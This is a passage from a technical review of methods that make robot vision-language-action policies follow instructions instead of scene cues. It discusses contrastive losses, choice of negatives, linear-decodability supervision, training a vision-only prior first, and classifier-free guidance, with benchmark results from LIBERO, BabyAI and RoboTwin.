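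[p(ℓᵢ|v,a)/q(ℓᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(ℓⱼ|v,a)/q(ℓⱼ)].

A softmax produces exactly these probabilities when the score is

f(v,a,ℓ) = log p(ℓ|v,a) − log q(ℓ) + c,

where c can depend on the scene and the action but not on the instruction. If the negatives come from p(ℓ|v), the instructions people give in that scene, the best score is the PMI plus this constant.

Subtracting the average loss from log N also gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Since the loss cannot be negative, this bound never exceeds log N. With N = 8, the limit is 2.08 nats, less than the 2.303 nats available at the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode.

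The estimate can fall short even when the limit is high enough. Take the obedient expert with a cup and a bowl, requested equally often, where the true value is 0.693 nats. With N = 2, the single negative is the same as the true instruction half the time, and the scorer can only guess. The best average loss is 0.347, and so is the estimate. With N = 8 the estimate rises to 0.626. (Darabi and Trivedi's proof treats the best loss as exactly log N minus the mutual information. That would make it zero in the N = 2 example, and negative whenever the mutual information exceeds log N. The bound itself is still valid.)

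### Negatives from other scenes test the scene

Most developers take their negatives from the whole dataset, usually from the other examples in the same training batch. The distribution q(ℓ) is then p(ℓ), the overall frequency of each instruction, and the best score has two parts:

log [p(ℓ|v,a)/p(ℓ)] = log [p(ℓ|v)/p(ℓ)] + log [p(ℓ|v,a)/p(ℓ|v)].

Averaging both sides gives the chain rule for mutual information,

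I(ℓ;v,a) = I(ℓ;v) + I(ℓ;a|v).

The first term measures how well the scene alone identifies the instruction, and only the second depends on the action. If a dataset has 100 equally common kitchens, each with its own task, the first term is log 100 = 4.6 nats and the second is zero. A scorer that recognises kitchens can then reach the lowest possible loss without using the action. A low InfoNCE loss on such data is evidence of the association between scenes and tasks that causes the scene shortcut.

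A wrong instruction must be feasible in the same scene to test whether the score depends on the action. If the scene has no eggplant, the scorer can reject "put the eggplant in the basket" without using the action. But if the robot picks up a cup that stands next to a bowl, the scorer needs the action to reject "pick up the bowl."

Even when the wrong instruction is feasible, the scorer can learn to reject it without using the action. If every recording in this kitchen shows someone picking up the cup, the scorer can learn to prefer "cup" to "bowl" whatever the arm does. The contrast tests the action only when each candidate is sometimes the correct instruction in that scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, or when a developer adds labels for the alternatives. Even then, it works mainly in early frames, before the arm's position reveals the task.

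### Some wrong instructions are right

Two frames from the same recording, or from two recordings of the same task, can end up in one batch, and the loss then counts a correct instruction as wrong. In a batch of 128 examples from ten equally common tasks, each example shares its task with 12.7 others on average. Even a perfect scorer then has a loss of about 2.6.

Duplicates do not change the ideal score, since the derivation allows for them, but they add noise. When the loss also trains the model to pick the right recording for an instruction, duplicates make it push apart the representations of recordings that show the same task.

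Developers can leave exact duplicates out of the softmax, but then log N − loss is no longer a lower bound. In the cup-and-bowl example with N = 8, the loss would fall to zero and the estimate would rise to 2.08 nats, three times the true value. Exact matching also misses paraphrases such as "grab the mug". When two tasks begin with the same grasp, a recording of that grasp fits both instructions.

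### Matching whole recordings to sentences

*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aligns recordings with instructions while training agents by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset with rewards. One network summarises the full sequence of states and actions, another encodes the instruction, and the loss raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false ones. This loss is a close relative of InfoNCE that classifies one pair at a time as true or false. *DAIL* samples the instructions for false pairs uniformly from the whole dataset, without checking that they are feasible.

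The method was tested in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with about 6,000 tasks, such as putting a yellow key next to a green ball. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training seeds. The second component of DAIL estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average.

| Version | Instructions from training | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 78.1 | 72.6 |
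| Alignment only | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Reward distribution only | 82.2 | 75.1 |
| Both | 89.2 | 81.7 |

On new instructions, the alignment term adds 4.7 points by itself and 6.6 points on top of the other component. The standard deviations are at most 1.6 points, so this is fairly solid evidence that the term helps in this setting. Weights between 0.2 and 1 worked about equally well, and performance fell at 0.01 and at 2.

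In the same tests, however, two imitation methods with their own contrastive objectives scored 57.9% and 71.2% on new instructions, compared with 74.1% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the data, which included trajectories from random and imperfect agents. A contrastive loss treats each of these trajectories as a true match for its instruction, even if the agent did something else.

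*Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), from a team at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, adds a symmetric InfoNCE term with a weight of 0.1 to a VLA's training loss and leaves exact duplicates out of the softmax. The VLA also has 32 "bottleneck tokens" between its inputs and actions. As training proceeds, the action part of the network loses direct access to the images and has to rely on these tokens.

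The team added the components one at a time and examined where in the image the action part attended. In an ordinary VLA, where the action part can use every image token, the contrastive term had no effect, and attention to the relevant object stayed near chance. With the bottleneck but no contrastive term, an early version of the model attended to a prominent object whatever the instruction said. With both, changing the instruction from moving a bowl to opening a cabinet drawer shifted attention from the bowl to the cabinet. The effect faded as training continued, which the team attributes to instructions that don't match the recorded task.

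The choice of negatives is another possible explanation. The training data come from several kinds of robot in many places, and each GPU processes only six examples at a time. If the loss compares examples within one GPU, each instruction has at most five negatives, most of them probably from visibly different scenes. The model could then match the instruction by recognizing the scene. The bottleneck tokens can also take information directly from the instruction, so they could match it by copying the sentence. Neither method requires the model to find the cabinet. The team reports no success rates for these variants, so it is unknown whether the shift in attention changed what the robot did.

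*MIRTH* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) uses InfoNCE in a similar place. It adds "reasoning tokens" between a VLA's inputs and its actions, and trains them to match both the input context and the action features of the same example, with the rest of the batch as negatives. The context includes the images, so the model can again find the match by recognising the scene.

### Contrasting objects instead of sentences

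Darabi and Trivedi avoid some of these problems by contrasting the objects that an instruction might refer to. Their system first turns the instruction into a short goal such as "grasp green mug". An object detector lists the objects in view, and an attention layer selects the one that fits the goal. The policy then receives a description of the selected object in place of the instruction.

The contrastive term trains the network to select objects. For each goal, the positive example is the object closest to the gripper when that step of the demonstration ended, and the negatives are other objects. If the negatives come from the same scene as the positive, the network cannot succeed by recognising the room, though it might still learn which object people usually pick up there.

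*ProGAL-VLA* reports, in its supplementary material, the effect of removing the contrastive term while keeping the rest of the design. The robot handled the wrong object in 22.4% of episodes without the term and 6.3% with it, and the success rate rose from 58.7% to 82.1% when the term was included. The right object ranked first among eight candidates 57% of the time without the term and 71% with it. OpenVLA, the underlying VLA, handled the wrong object in 41.2% of episodes.

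Removing the loss also removes the automatically generated labels that link goals to objects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from those labels and how much from the contrastive form. An ordinary classification loss on the same labels might work as well. It is also unclear whether the policy receives the camera image. The main paper lists both the image and the selected object as inputs, while the supplement lists only the selected object. If the policy does receive the image, it could still learn the shortcut of ignoring the selection.

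### Contrast at the output

A contrastive scorer can also score finished actions. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a billion-parameter scorer, CoVer, separately from the policy. They trained it on BridgeData V2 in batches of 32,768, which raises the log N limit to 10.4 nats. In an earlier test, raising the batch size from 2,048 to 8,192 made it better at picking the right action.

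When the robot is running, a vision-language model first rewrites the instruction in eight ways, and the policy proposes five actions for each. CoVer scores all 40 actions against the original instruction and chooses the wording with the highest average score. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring action for that wording. Kwok and colleagues tested this in SimplerEnv with deliberately difficult phrasings. π0 alone succeeded 41.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7% of the time on new tasks in scenes with several objects. Adding CoVer raised these rates by about 16 and 31 points, respectively. Using one random rewording without the scorer had little effect (42.3% and 28.7%).

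CoVer's training is less well suited to instruction following than these gains suggest. The loss matches actions to pairs of scene and instruction, and a wrong candidate from the batch replaces the whole pair. It therefore estimates

I(a;v,ℓ) = I(a;v) + I(a;ℓ|v),

and the scorer can reject most negatives because the scene is wrong. Kwok and colleagues also add 16 synthetic rewordings of each instruction to the training data, so two phrasings of the same command can end up as negatives for each other. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, criticise CoVer for this kind of false negative.

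The comparison did not include a version of CoVer without access to the instruction, so some of the gain may come from choosing smoother or more accurate movements. CoVer, like any scorer, can also choose only among the actions that the policy proposes, so it cannot select a correct one if none of the 40 goes toward the requested object.

Kondoh and colleagues use their own scorer during training. They fine-tune π0.5 on demonstrations whose weights depend on a learned reward. One part of the reward judges whether an action looks like an expert's. The other judges whether the instruction, scene and action belong together, and it learns from three kinds of altered example:

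- **Swapped instruction:** the original scene and action with another instruction. A filter removes instructions that are too similar to the true one or too obviously different.
- **Swapped action:** the original scene and instruction with another action.
- **Both swapped:** the original scene with another instruction and an action recorded for that instruction. These pairs may be right or wrong, so the method treats them as unlabelled.

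The third kind of example matters because a scorer can handle the first two by checking the instruction and the action separately. Suppose all recordings in a kitchen show someone picking up the cup. The scorer can reject "pick up the bowl" as an unusual instruction for this kitchen, and a reach for the bowl as an unusual action, without checking whether the instruction and action match. Both checks would also reject a reach for the bowl after "pick up the bowl", even though the action matches the instruction. Treating such examples as possibly correct reduces the training pressure to reject them.

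The ablations fit this reasoning. The table shows success rates averaged over the four suites of LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of LIBERO. "Changed task" means the robot must do a different task from the original, and "moved objects" means objects start in new places. Each row from the third to the last adds one component.

| Training | Changed task | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24.8 | 26.8 |
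| Reward for expert-like actions only | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| + swapped instructions and swapped actions | 31.8 | 38.8 |
| + penalty on overconfident scores | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| + examples with both swapped | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| + similar instructions when estimating future reward | 41.0 | 40.8 |
| + similar instructions when training the policy | 36.3 | 40.5 |

The two simpler swaps added almost nothing to success on changed tasks, while the examples with both swapped added 4.7 points. But with 100 trials per suite, the standard error of a difference between rows is about three points, so the effect of each step is uncertain. The full method (the second-to-last row) beat the version without swaps by 9.8 points on changed tasks, which is better evidence that the swaps help as a group. Most of the improvement with moved objects came before any instruction swapping.

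### Lowering the probability of an action under a wrong instruction

CounterAlign comes closest to applying negatives to the policy, but it still trains the policy on demonstrated actions with their true instructions, and the reward only changes each demonstration's weight in training. None of the methods in this section directly lowers the probability of a demonstrated action when the instruction is wrong.

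A loss could do this by using the policy as its own scorer, with f = log π(a|v,ℓ). InfoNCE then becomes

−log [π(a|v,ℓ) / Σᵢ π(a|v,ℓᵢ)],

and subtracting it from log N gives

log π(a|v,ℓ) − log [(1/N) Σᵢ π(a|v,ℓᵢ)].

If the candidates come from p(ℓ|v), the average in the second term approximates p(a|v), so the whole expression estimates the PMI in its action form. The vision-only prior comes from the policy itself, and training changes both terms.

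Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to a demonstrated reach for the cup, whether the instruction is "cup" or "bowl". With these two instructions as candidates, the loss is 0.693 and the estimated PMI is zero. If the probability under "bowl" drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.105 and the estimate rises to 0.588. The behaviour cloning loss on the cup recording is the same in both cases.

The policy still would not learn how to pick up the bowl, only that reaching for the cup is wrong. The remaining probability could go to any other movement. Like the mutual-information bonus described earlier, the loss would discourage movements that suit both tasks. With flow matching, the obvious equivalent is to increase the squared error under the wrong instruction, but that error can grow without limit, so a developer would have to cap the penalty.

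### Can a policy contain the instruction without using it?

Most contrastive terms train a policy's internal features to carry information about the instruction, but rely on the action loss to train the policy to use that information. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, give reason to doubt that this is enough. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. In LIBERO-Object scenes, they changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. The robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

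They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal features, on the two VLAs. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after the models trained on the robot tasks. Changing the instruction also changed the action predictions in intermediate layers. The models therefore encoded the instruction and it had some influence, but it rarely determined which object the robot took.

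The probes used the features of the instruction tokens, which start out as the words "BBQ sauce", so recovering the name from them shows only that later layers did not erase it. The model may still not have connected the name to a bottle in the image. In one example, attention from the tokens of the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction had changed to BBQ sauce, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce.

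In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the target in the image features instead. Their probe classified each patch on an object as part of the requested object or of another one. In OpenWAM, a world-action model that mostly ignored changed instructions, the probe's average accuracy was 51.5%, barely above chance. After the model was trained on demonstrations of several tasks per scene, the probe's accuracy was 77.5%, and the model followed instructions much more often.

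Linear-decodability supervision (LDS) turns this probe into a training loss. Small linear heads on three of the model's layers predict which parts of the image belong to the requested object, and their error trains the model as well as the heads. Each recorded scene is paired with several feasible instructions and a mask showing the target of each. The added instructions have no demonstrated actions, and the heads are used only during training.

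LDS meets the condition that many InfoNCE losses miss, since the same image has different right answers under different instructions. Ji and colleagues express this with two objects, A and B. Let U be the part of the difference between their features that stays the same when the instruction changes, and I the part that changes sign. A linear head with weights w identifies the right object under both instructions only if

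w·(U + I) > 0 and w·(U − I) < 0,

which together require w·I > |w·U|. A strong I makes this easier to satisfy, while U favours the same object every time. In one layer of OpenWAM, training with LDS increased the size of I from 3.4 to 14.1 and reduced that of U from 26.1 to 22.9. The direction of both stayed nearly the same, so the loss seems to have amplified a weak signal that was already there.

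The effect on behaviour was large. The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO-CF, where the robot receives a counterfactual instruction, and on the standard LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Training | Completes requested task | Completes original task instead | Standard LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | without LDS | 5.1 | 80.9 | 94.0 |
| OpenWAM | with LDS | 65.1 | 11.4 | 89.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | without LDS | 23.5 | 60.5 | 96.0 |
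| InternW0-Δ | with LDS | 74.6 | 12.3 | 96.8 |
| LingBot-VA | without LDS | 12.3 | 48.1 | 89.0 |
| LingBot-VA | with LDS | 29.8 | 28.9 | 88.2 |

These averages come largely from scenes that provided masks for LDS. When Ji and colleagues removed all masks from some scenes, OpenWAM still completed the requested task in 49.6% of trials there, and InternW0-Δ in 67.7%, so the models kept much of the benefit in scenes without masks. A test on a real two-armed robot used demonstrations of pressing only a red button. With LDS, all three models pressed the green or blue button in ten out of ten trials. Without LDS, two models never succeeded and the third succeeded in four trials.

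Experiments without retraining support the idea that the signal controls behaviour. Amplifying I at the requested object raised OpenWAM's success on the picking tasks in LIBERO-CF from 3.8% to 53.0%, and shifting the U component toward that object raised it to 50.8%. Both interventions give the model the location of the right object. They therefore show that the model acts on the signal when it is strong, but not whether it can find the object by itself.

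The results of Jiang and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues are compatible because the target's name can be easy to recover from the instruction tokens even when the image features barely mark the object it refers to. A loss that only preserves the instruction has little to improve, since the tokens already encode the name almost perfectly. LDS instead marks the object in the image, but it needs masks and alternative instructions that ordinary robot datasets lack. This supervision adds information to the data, which lets LDS work in scenes with a single demonstrated task, where an exact PMI term would be constant.

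Stronger grounding did not always lead to task success. In a simulated two-armed picking test, LingBot-VA with LDS reached the requested object in 88.4% of trials but completed the task in only 34.8%. In placement tasks, its share of valid grasps fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. Ji and colleagues suspect that this model's image and action features share so many weights that training one disturbs the other. All three models are world-action models, and it remains untested whether the same loss would work as well in a VLA such as π0.5.

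## How else can a vision-only policy be used to strengthen the instruction?

LangForce trains a vision-only branch and a full branch together and combines them in one loss. Other methods keep the behaviour-cloning loss and use the vision-only policy in a different way. They start from Bayes' theorem,

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ p(a|v) · p(ℓ|a,v),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The vision-only prior p(a|v) covers the actions that make sense in the scene, and the likelihood p(ℓ|a,v) favours the ones that fit the instruction. BayesVLA and APT train the prior first and add the instruction afterwards. Guidance leaves the trained policy as it is and amplifies the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction while the robot is running.

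### Training the prior first

BayesVLA divides each task at the moment the gripper makes contact. Before contact, the prior is AnyGrasp, an existing model that proposes many grasps from the camera image alone. A second network scores each proposal against the instruction, using features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only this scoring network is trained. The incorrect grasps in its training come from the same scene as the correct one, so it can't reject them just by recognising the room. If the proposals followed p(a|v), the ideal score would be the PMI plus a constant, by the same reasoning as for InfoNCE.

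After contact, Xu and colleagues train a diffusion model (a close relative of flow matching) in two stages:

1. Train it to generate movements from images alone, using half of the recordings.
2. Freeze it and insert new attention layers. These receive the instruction, along with image patches weighted by how well they match it. Train only the new layers and the action head, using the other half.

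APT, from an overlapping team, drops the grasping model and applies the idea to a whole VLA. Xu and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Train ten attention layers of the action expert on half of the pretraining data, with the instruction masked and the Qwen3-VL backbone frozen.
2. Insert ten new layers between them, unmask the instruction, and train all twenty on the full data. The backbone can either stay frozen or train as well.

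APT therefore keeps adjusting its prior in the second stage, while BayesVLA leaves its prior fixed.

### Results on unseen objects and instructions

Both methods were tested on the same simulated pick-and-place benchmark. Each scene contains four of 25 objects, and the target is chosen at random, so a policy needs the instruction even in familiar settings. The table shows success rates in percent. "New surroundings" means unfamiliar backgrounds and lighting as well as unfamiliar objects.

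| Policy | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen container | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, in the BayesVLA paper | 48 | 38 | 40 | 32 |
| BayesVLA | 84 | 56 | 60 | 46 |
| π0.5, in the APT paper | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| APT network, one stage, frozen backbone | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| APT, two stages, frozen backbone | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| APT network, one stage, trained backbone | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
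| APT, two stages, trained backbone | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

BayesVLA beats π0.5 by 14 to 36 points in its own paper. But π0.5 scores far higher in the APT paper, and BayesVLA would only match those scores on seen objects and fall below them elsewhere. BayesVLA's lead also depends on AnyGrasp. A version that kept the two training stages but dropped the separate grasping phase scored slightly below π0.5. Removing the two stages as well lowered success further in every setting, so the order of training seems to help.

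The APT paper gives better evidence for this because it compares one-stage and two-stage training of the same network. Two-stage training raises the average score across the four suites by 23.5 points with a frozen backbone and by 22 with a trained one. Every score is an even number, which suggests 50 trials per suite. The standard error of the difference between two such averages would then be about 4.5 points, so chance cannot explain gains this large.

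In the hardest suite, with new objects and new surroundings, Xu and colleagues also measured how often the policy followed the instruction, whether or not it completed the task. APT followed the instruction in 82% of trials and π0.5 in 62%. The gap in task success was smaller, with APT at 58% or 62%, depending on the backbone, and π0.5 at 50%. Many of APT's failures in this suite therefore came from mishandling the object rather than choosing the wrong one.

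On a real robot arm, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with unseen objects and π0.5 in 36 of 80. When one prompt contained two tasks in a row, APT completed both in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 in none. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training the prior first, because the two policies also differ in their backbones, pretraining data and action formats.

LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of LIBERO, includes tests that ask for a different object in a familiar scene. APT with a trained backbone averaged 28% on these tests, LangForce 21% and π0.5 about 1%. The π0.5 figure is again uncertain, because Kondoh and colleagues measured 24.8% on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks after ordinary behaviour cloning.

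### A better starting point, but no larger incentive

The BayesVLA paper explains its gains with the bound described earlier, in which ε is the upper limit on H(ℓ|v) and therefore on how much language can lower the loss. Xu and colleagues argue that training the prior first avoids the shortcut, because the first stage is meant to produce a vision-only policy and the loss can then fall further only if the network uses the instruction. The APT paper makes the same argument.

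But the bound applies to the second stage too. If the prior has reached its best possible loss, the instruction can lower that loss by at most ε. This is the same incentive that, according to the argument, is too weak in ordinary training.

A vision-only policy can serve as the starting point for training. A new action expert can't yet turn images into movements, so early in training it mostly learns to do that, and it may settle on visual cues before it learns anything from the words. An expert already trained on images makes fewer errors in turning images into movements, so a larger share of its remaining errors can be corrected only by using the instruction.

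BayesVLA's split of the recordings might also slightly increase the incentive to use the instruction. A prior that has partly memorised one half will predict actions in the other half less well, which leaves more to be predicted from the instruction. APT's second stage includes the recordings from the first, so it should benefit less from this.

The results on LIBERO-Object fit this account. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a random frame and measured an entropy of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. The image almost completely determines the instruction, so a policy can fit the training data almost without using language. Training in two stages therefore helped little. When the test asked for a different object in a familiar scene, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 1% for π0.5.

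The same classifier gave an average entropy of 0.072 nats on the pick-and-place data, which probably understates how much the instruction matters there. With four equally likely targets, the uncertainty at the first frame is log 4 = 1.386 nats. For the average to be as low as 0.072, either the arm's position reveals the target in about 95% of frames or the classifier has memorised its training images.

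APT's ablations suggest that much of its benefit depends on adding new layers dedicated to language, as well as on pretraining. If the main problem were noisy gradients damaging the backbone, freezing the backbone should help even without a pretrained prior. But in one-stage training, freezing it made almost no difference with unseen objects (58% against 56%) and lowered success with an unseen container from 66% to 40%. Pretraining every layer of the action expert and adding no new ones gave 56% on unseen objects, no better than one-stage training. Pretraining half the layers and then adding the other half gave 74%.

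APT may also leave more possible actions for an instruction to select from. When Xu and colleagues gave policies a vague instruction to move any of four cans to a bowl, the one-stage policy chose the red can 61% of the time and the black one 36%, while APT chose each of the four at least sometimes.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Guidance uses the PMI directly. Dividing the likelihood in Bayes' theorem by p(ℓ|v) turns the proportionality into an equation:

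π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) · exp(PMI).

The trained policy is thus the vision-only prior, adjusted by the PMI of each action. Multiplying the PMI by a weight w changes the size of this adjustment:

π_w(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) · exp(w·PMI) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At w = 0 this is the vision-only prior, and at w = 1 it is the original policy. A larger w raises the probability of actions that the instruction already makes more likely and lowers the probability of the others.

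Suppose the prior gives a reach for the cup a probability of 0.9 and a reach for the bowl 0.1. Told "pick up the bowl", the policy raises the bowl to 0.4, which is an improvement but still leaves the cup more likely. The ratio of policy to prior is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the bowl and 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 for the cup. At w = 2, the unnormalised values are

- bowl: 0.1 × 4² = 1.6
- cup: 0.9 × 0.667² = 0.4

and the probability of the bowl is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for policies that respond less to the instruction.

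| Policy's probability of "bowl" (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

If the policy gives the bowl a probability of 0.1 with or without the instruction, the PMI is zero and no weight has any effect. If the instruction slightly lowers the probability of the right action, guidance makes the policy worse. It can also amplify a wrong response, such as a memorised movement that the words trigger. (A later section describes a form of guidance that separates this route from the one through the image.)

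Guidance has one advantage over a PMI term in training. The limit I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v) applies to the instructions in the training data, while guidance uses the instruction a person has just given. Even if each training scene had only one instruction, pretraining could still let a policy respond to a new request, and guidance could strengthen that response.

For a flow-matching policy, the usual method applies the formula at every denoising step. The policy predicts one direction with the instruction, u(ℓ), and one without it, u(∅), then follows u(∅) + w·(u(ℓ) − u(∅)). This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and image generators also use it to make pictures match their prompts more closely.

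### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues apply guidance to finished movements, so that it also works for policies that don't use flow matching. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes

a_guided = a_without + w·(a_with − a_without),

where the two actions are the outputs without and with the instruction. They describe this as a heuristic. It matches the probability formula if both outputs follow bell curves of equal width, but a choice between two objects doesn't look like that. Suppose the bowl is 10 cm to the right of the cup, and the vision-only policy heads for the cup. If the full policy drifts 6 cm towards the bowl, w = 1.5 extends this to 9 cm. If it already heads straight for the bowl, w = 1.5 sends the arm 5 cm too far. The policy gets new images after each run of actions and may correct itself, but a large weight can still spoil a good movement.

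The training-free version gets its vision-only action by giving the same policy a blank instruction. The other version uses a separate policy trained on the same scenes without language. Fang and colleagues tested both on LIBERO-CF, which consists of feasible tasks that nobody demonstrated in the scene. They chose w = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and w = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. All results are percentages.

| Policy | Guidance | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes original task |
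|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | blank instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | trained prior | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
| π0 | none | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | blank instruction | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | trained prior | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | blank instruction | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | trained prior | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |

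Guidance can make a policy less likely to do its habitual task without making it much more likely to do the requested one. With a trained prior, π0.5 completes the requested task 8.5 percentage points more often, a gain far too large to be chance over 2,500 trials. But it completes the original task 24.7 points less often, so many trials that used to end in the wrong task now complete neither. The gap is larger for OpenVLA-OFT, which loses 37.6 points on the original task and gains 1.7 on the requested one.

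The trained prior works better than a blank instruction, perhaps because a full policy has rarely seen a blank instruction and may respond to it oddly. Image generators usually train a single network to predict both with and without a prompt, by blanking the prompt at random during training. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way and applied guidance, success on CF-Spatial was 3.7%, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy without guidance. Blanking instructions trains the whole network to act without them, which is the tendency guidance is supposed to counter.

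The damage may depend on the data and the task. One BayesVLA ablation replaces the two-stage training for the phase after contact with classifier-free guidance. It performed about as well as the full method in three of the four pick-and-place suites and 12 points worse in the one with unseen containers. But a separate grasping phase had already chosen the object, so guidance only had to help with placement.

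Xu and colleagues also tried classifier guidance, the most literal use of Bayes' theorem. They trained a separate classifier to judge whether a movement fits the instruction, then used its gradient to steer the vision-only policy. The success rate was 0% in all four suites. The classifier did well on its training data, but its gradient pointed in the wrong direction after even mild changes. Any method that relies on p(ℓ|a,v) needs an estimate that stays accurate on new scenes and movements.

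In experiments on a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues kept 20 demonstrations of the usual task and varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative task. The totals below cover four alternative tasks with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

With no demonstrations, guidance improved only the task that π0.5 could sometimes do already, and the other three stayed at zero. With one demonstration of each task, guidance helped about as much as recording a second demonstration. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance cannot supply a missing skill. Guidance also increased the time to compute each run of actions from 80 ms to about 130 ms, and the separate prior roughly doubled memory use.

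### Gains that the subtraction cannot explain

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, apply a similar formula, called Residual Semantic Steering, and combine it with training on many paraphrases of each instruction. Steering alone raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 75.9% to 84.4% across nine instruction settings, most of which blanked, shuffled or masked the words.

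The largest gains came when the instruction carried little or no information. With a blank instruction, success rose from 50.1% to 70.5%. The subtraction cannot have caused this improvement, because the predictions with and without a blank instruction are identical and their difference is zero. This result also hardly depends on the weight, staying between 68.8% and 70.5% for every weight from 1.05 to 3. Zhan and colleagues report a lower training loss for the steered versions, which a change made only at run time could not produce. The steered policies must therefore have trained differently, possibly with some instructions blanked.

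Success with a blank instruction also doesn't show that a policy follows language, because a policy that used the scene shortcut whenever its instruction was unclear would do equally well. The steered π0.5 scored 87.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 99.4% on Object, 10.8% on Goal and 84.8% on Long, close to the scores of the QwenGR00T policy trained without language.

Other tests in the same paper did require the instruction. On reworded LIBERO-Goal commands, steering alone raised average success from 45.1% to 49.3% for π0 and from 75.6% to 76.4% for π0.5. Zhan and colleagues also removed two tasks from LIBERO-Goal's training data, then briefly trained π0.5 on a few demonstrations of them. Average success on the two tasks was 49.7% without steering and 48.0% with it. Training on paraphrases raised the average to 55.7%.

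Too much steering made π0 worse. Its average over the nine settings fell from 67.4% at a weight of 1.25 to 51.1% at 3, and its success with ordinary instructions fell from 92.5% to 82.0%. π0.5 was less sensitive to the weight.

The theory behind the method also leaves out grounding, the hardest part of following an instruction, which depends on how the words and the image interact. Zhan and colleagues treat this interaction as negligible and approximate each action's score as one term for the image plus one for the instruction, so that steering multiplies only the instruction's term. Under this assumption, the word "bowl" would favour the same movements wherever the bowl was.

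### A policy that guidance did not help

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that doesn't reward the scene shortcut. The test starts from the same scene several times and requests a different object each time. A policy passes only if, every time, the first object it moves at least 5 cm is the requested one.

Li and colleagues applied guidance to DM0.5, a flow-matching VLA trained on demonstrations from the simulated two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. The scene had a red, a green and a blue block. Without guidance, DM0.5 passed on none of ten starting arrangements, and on seven of them it moved the same block first regardless of the instruction. They then amplified the instruction at every denoising step, using the same images and noise for both predictions, but DM0.5 still passed on none of the ten with weights of 2, 3 or 5.

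This measure is strict, and a policy that picked blocks at random would pass on only 3.7% of arrangements. The results of individual trials don't rule out a small benefit from guidance. DM0.5 completed the requested task in 12 of 30 trials without guidance, and in 11, 16 and 14 with guidance at the three weights. With so few trials, chance alone could explain these differences.

The formula predicts this failure if the instruction has almost no effect on which block the policy prefers. Training on RoboTwin's block tasks does little to teach the policy to use the instruction, because each task has a single fixed goal and its instructions only paraphrase that goal.

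Li and colleagues also checked whether DM0.5 could do the task once the block had been chosen for it. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 moved the open gripper to the requested block, then DM0.5 took over with the original instruction. DM0.5 now passed on seven of the ten arrangements and completed 27 of 30 trials. It could handle the blocks but had not learned to use the instruction to choose between them, so guidance had too little preference to amplify.

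### What guidance implies for a training loss

A training loss can reproduce guidance exactly. Suppose a developer freezes the original policy and its prior, and uses the PMI between them as a reward for a new policy, q. The new policy chooses its own actions and pays a penalty for moving away from the prior:

maximise w·E[PMI] − KL(q‖p(a|v)).

E is the average over the actions that q takes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The solution is the guided policy, q = p(a|v)·exp(w·PMI)/Z. Training this way would avoid the second prediction at run time, but the trained policy could not choose the right object where guidance fails.

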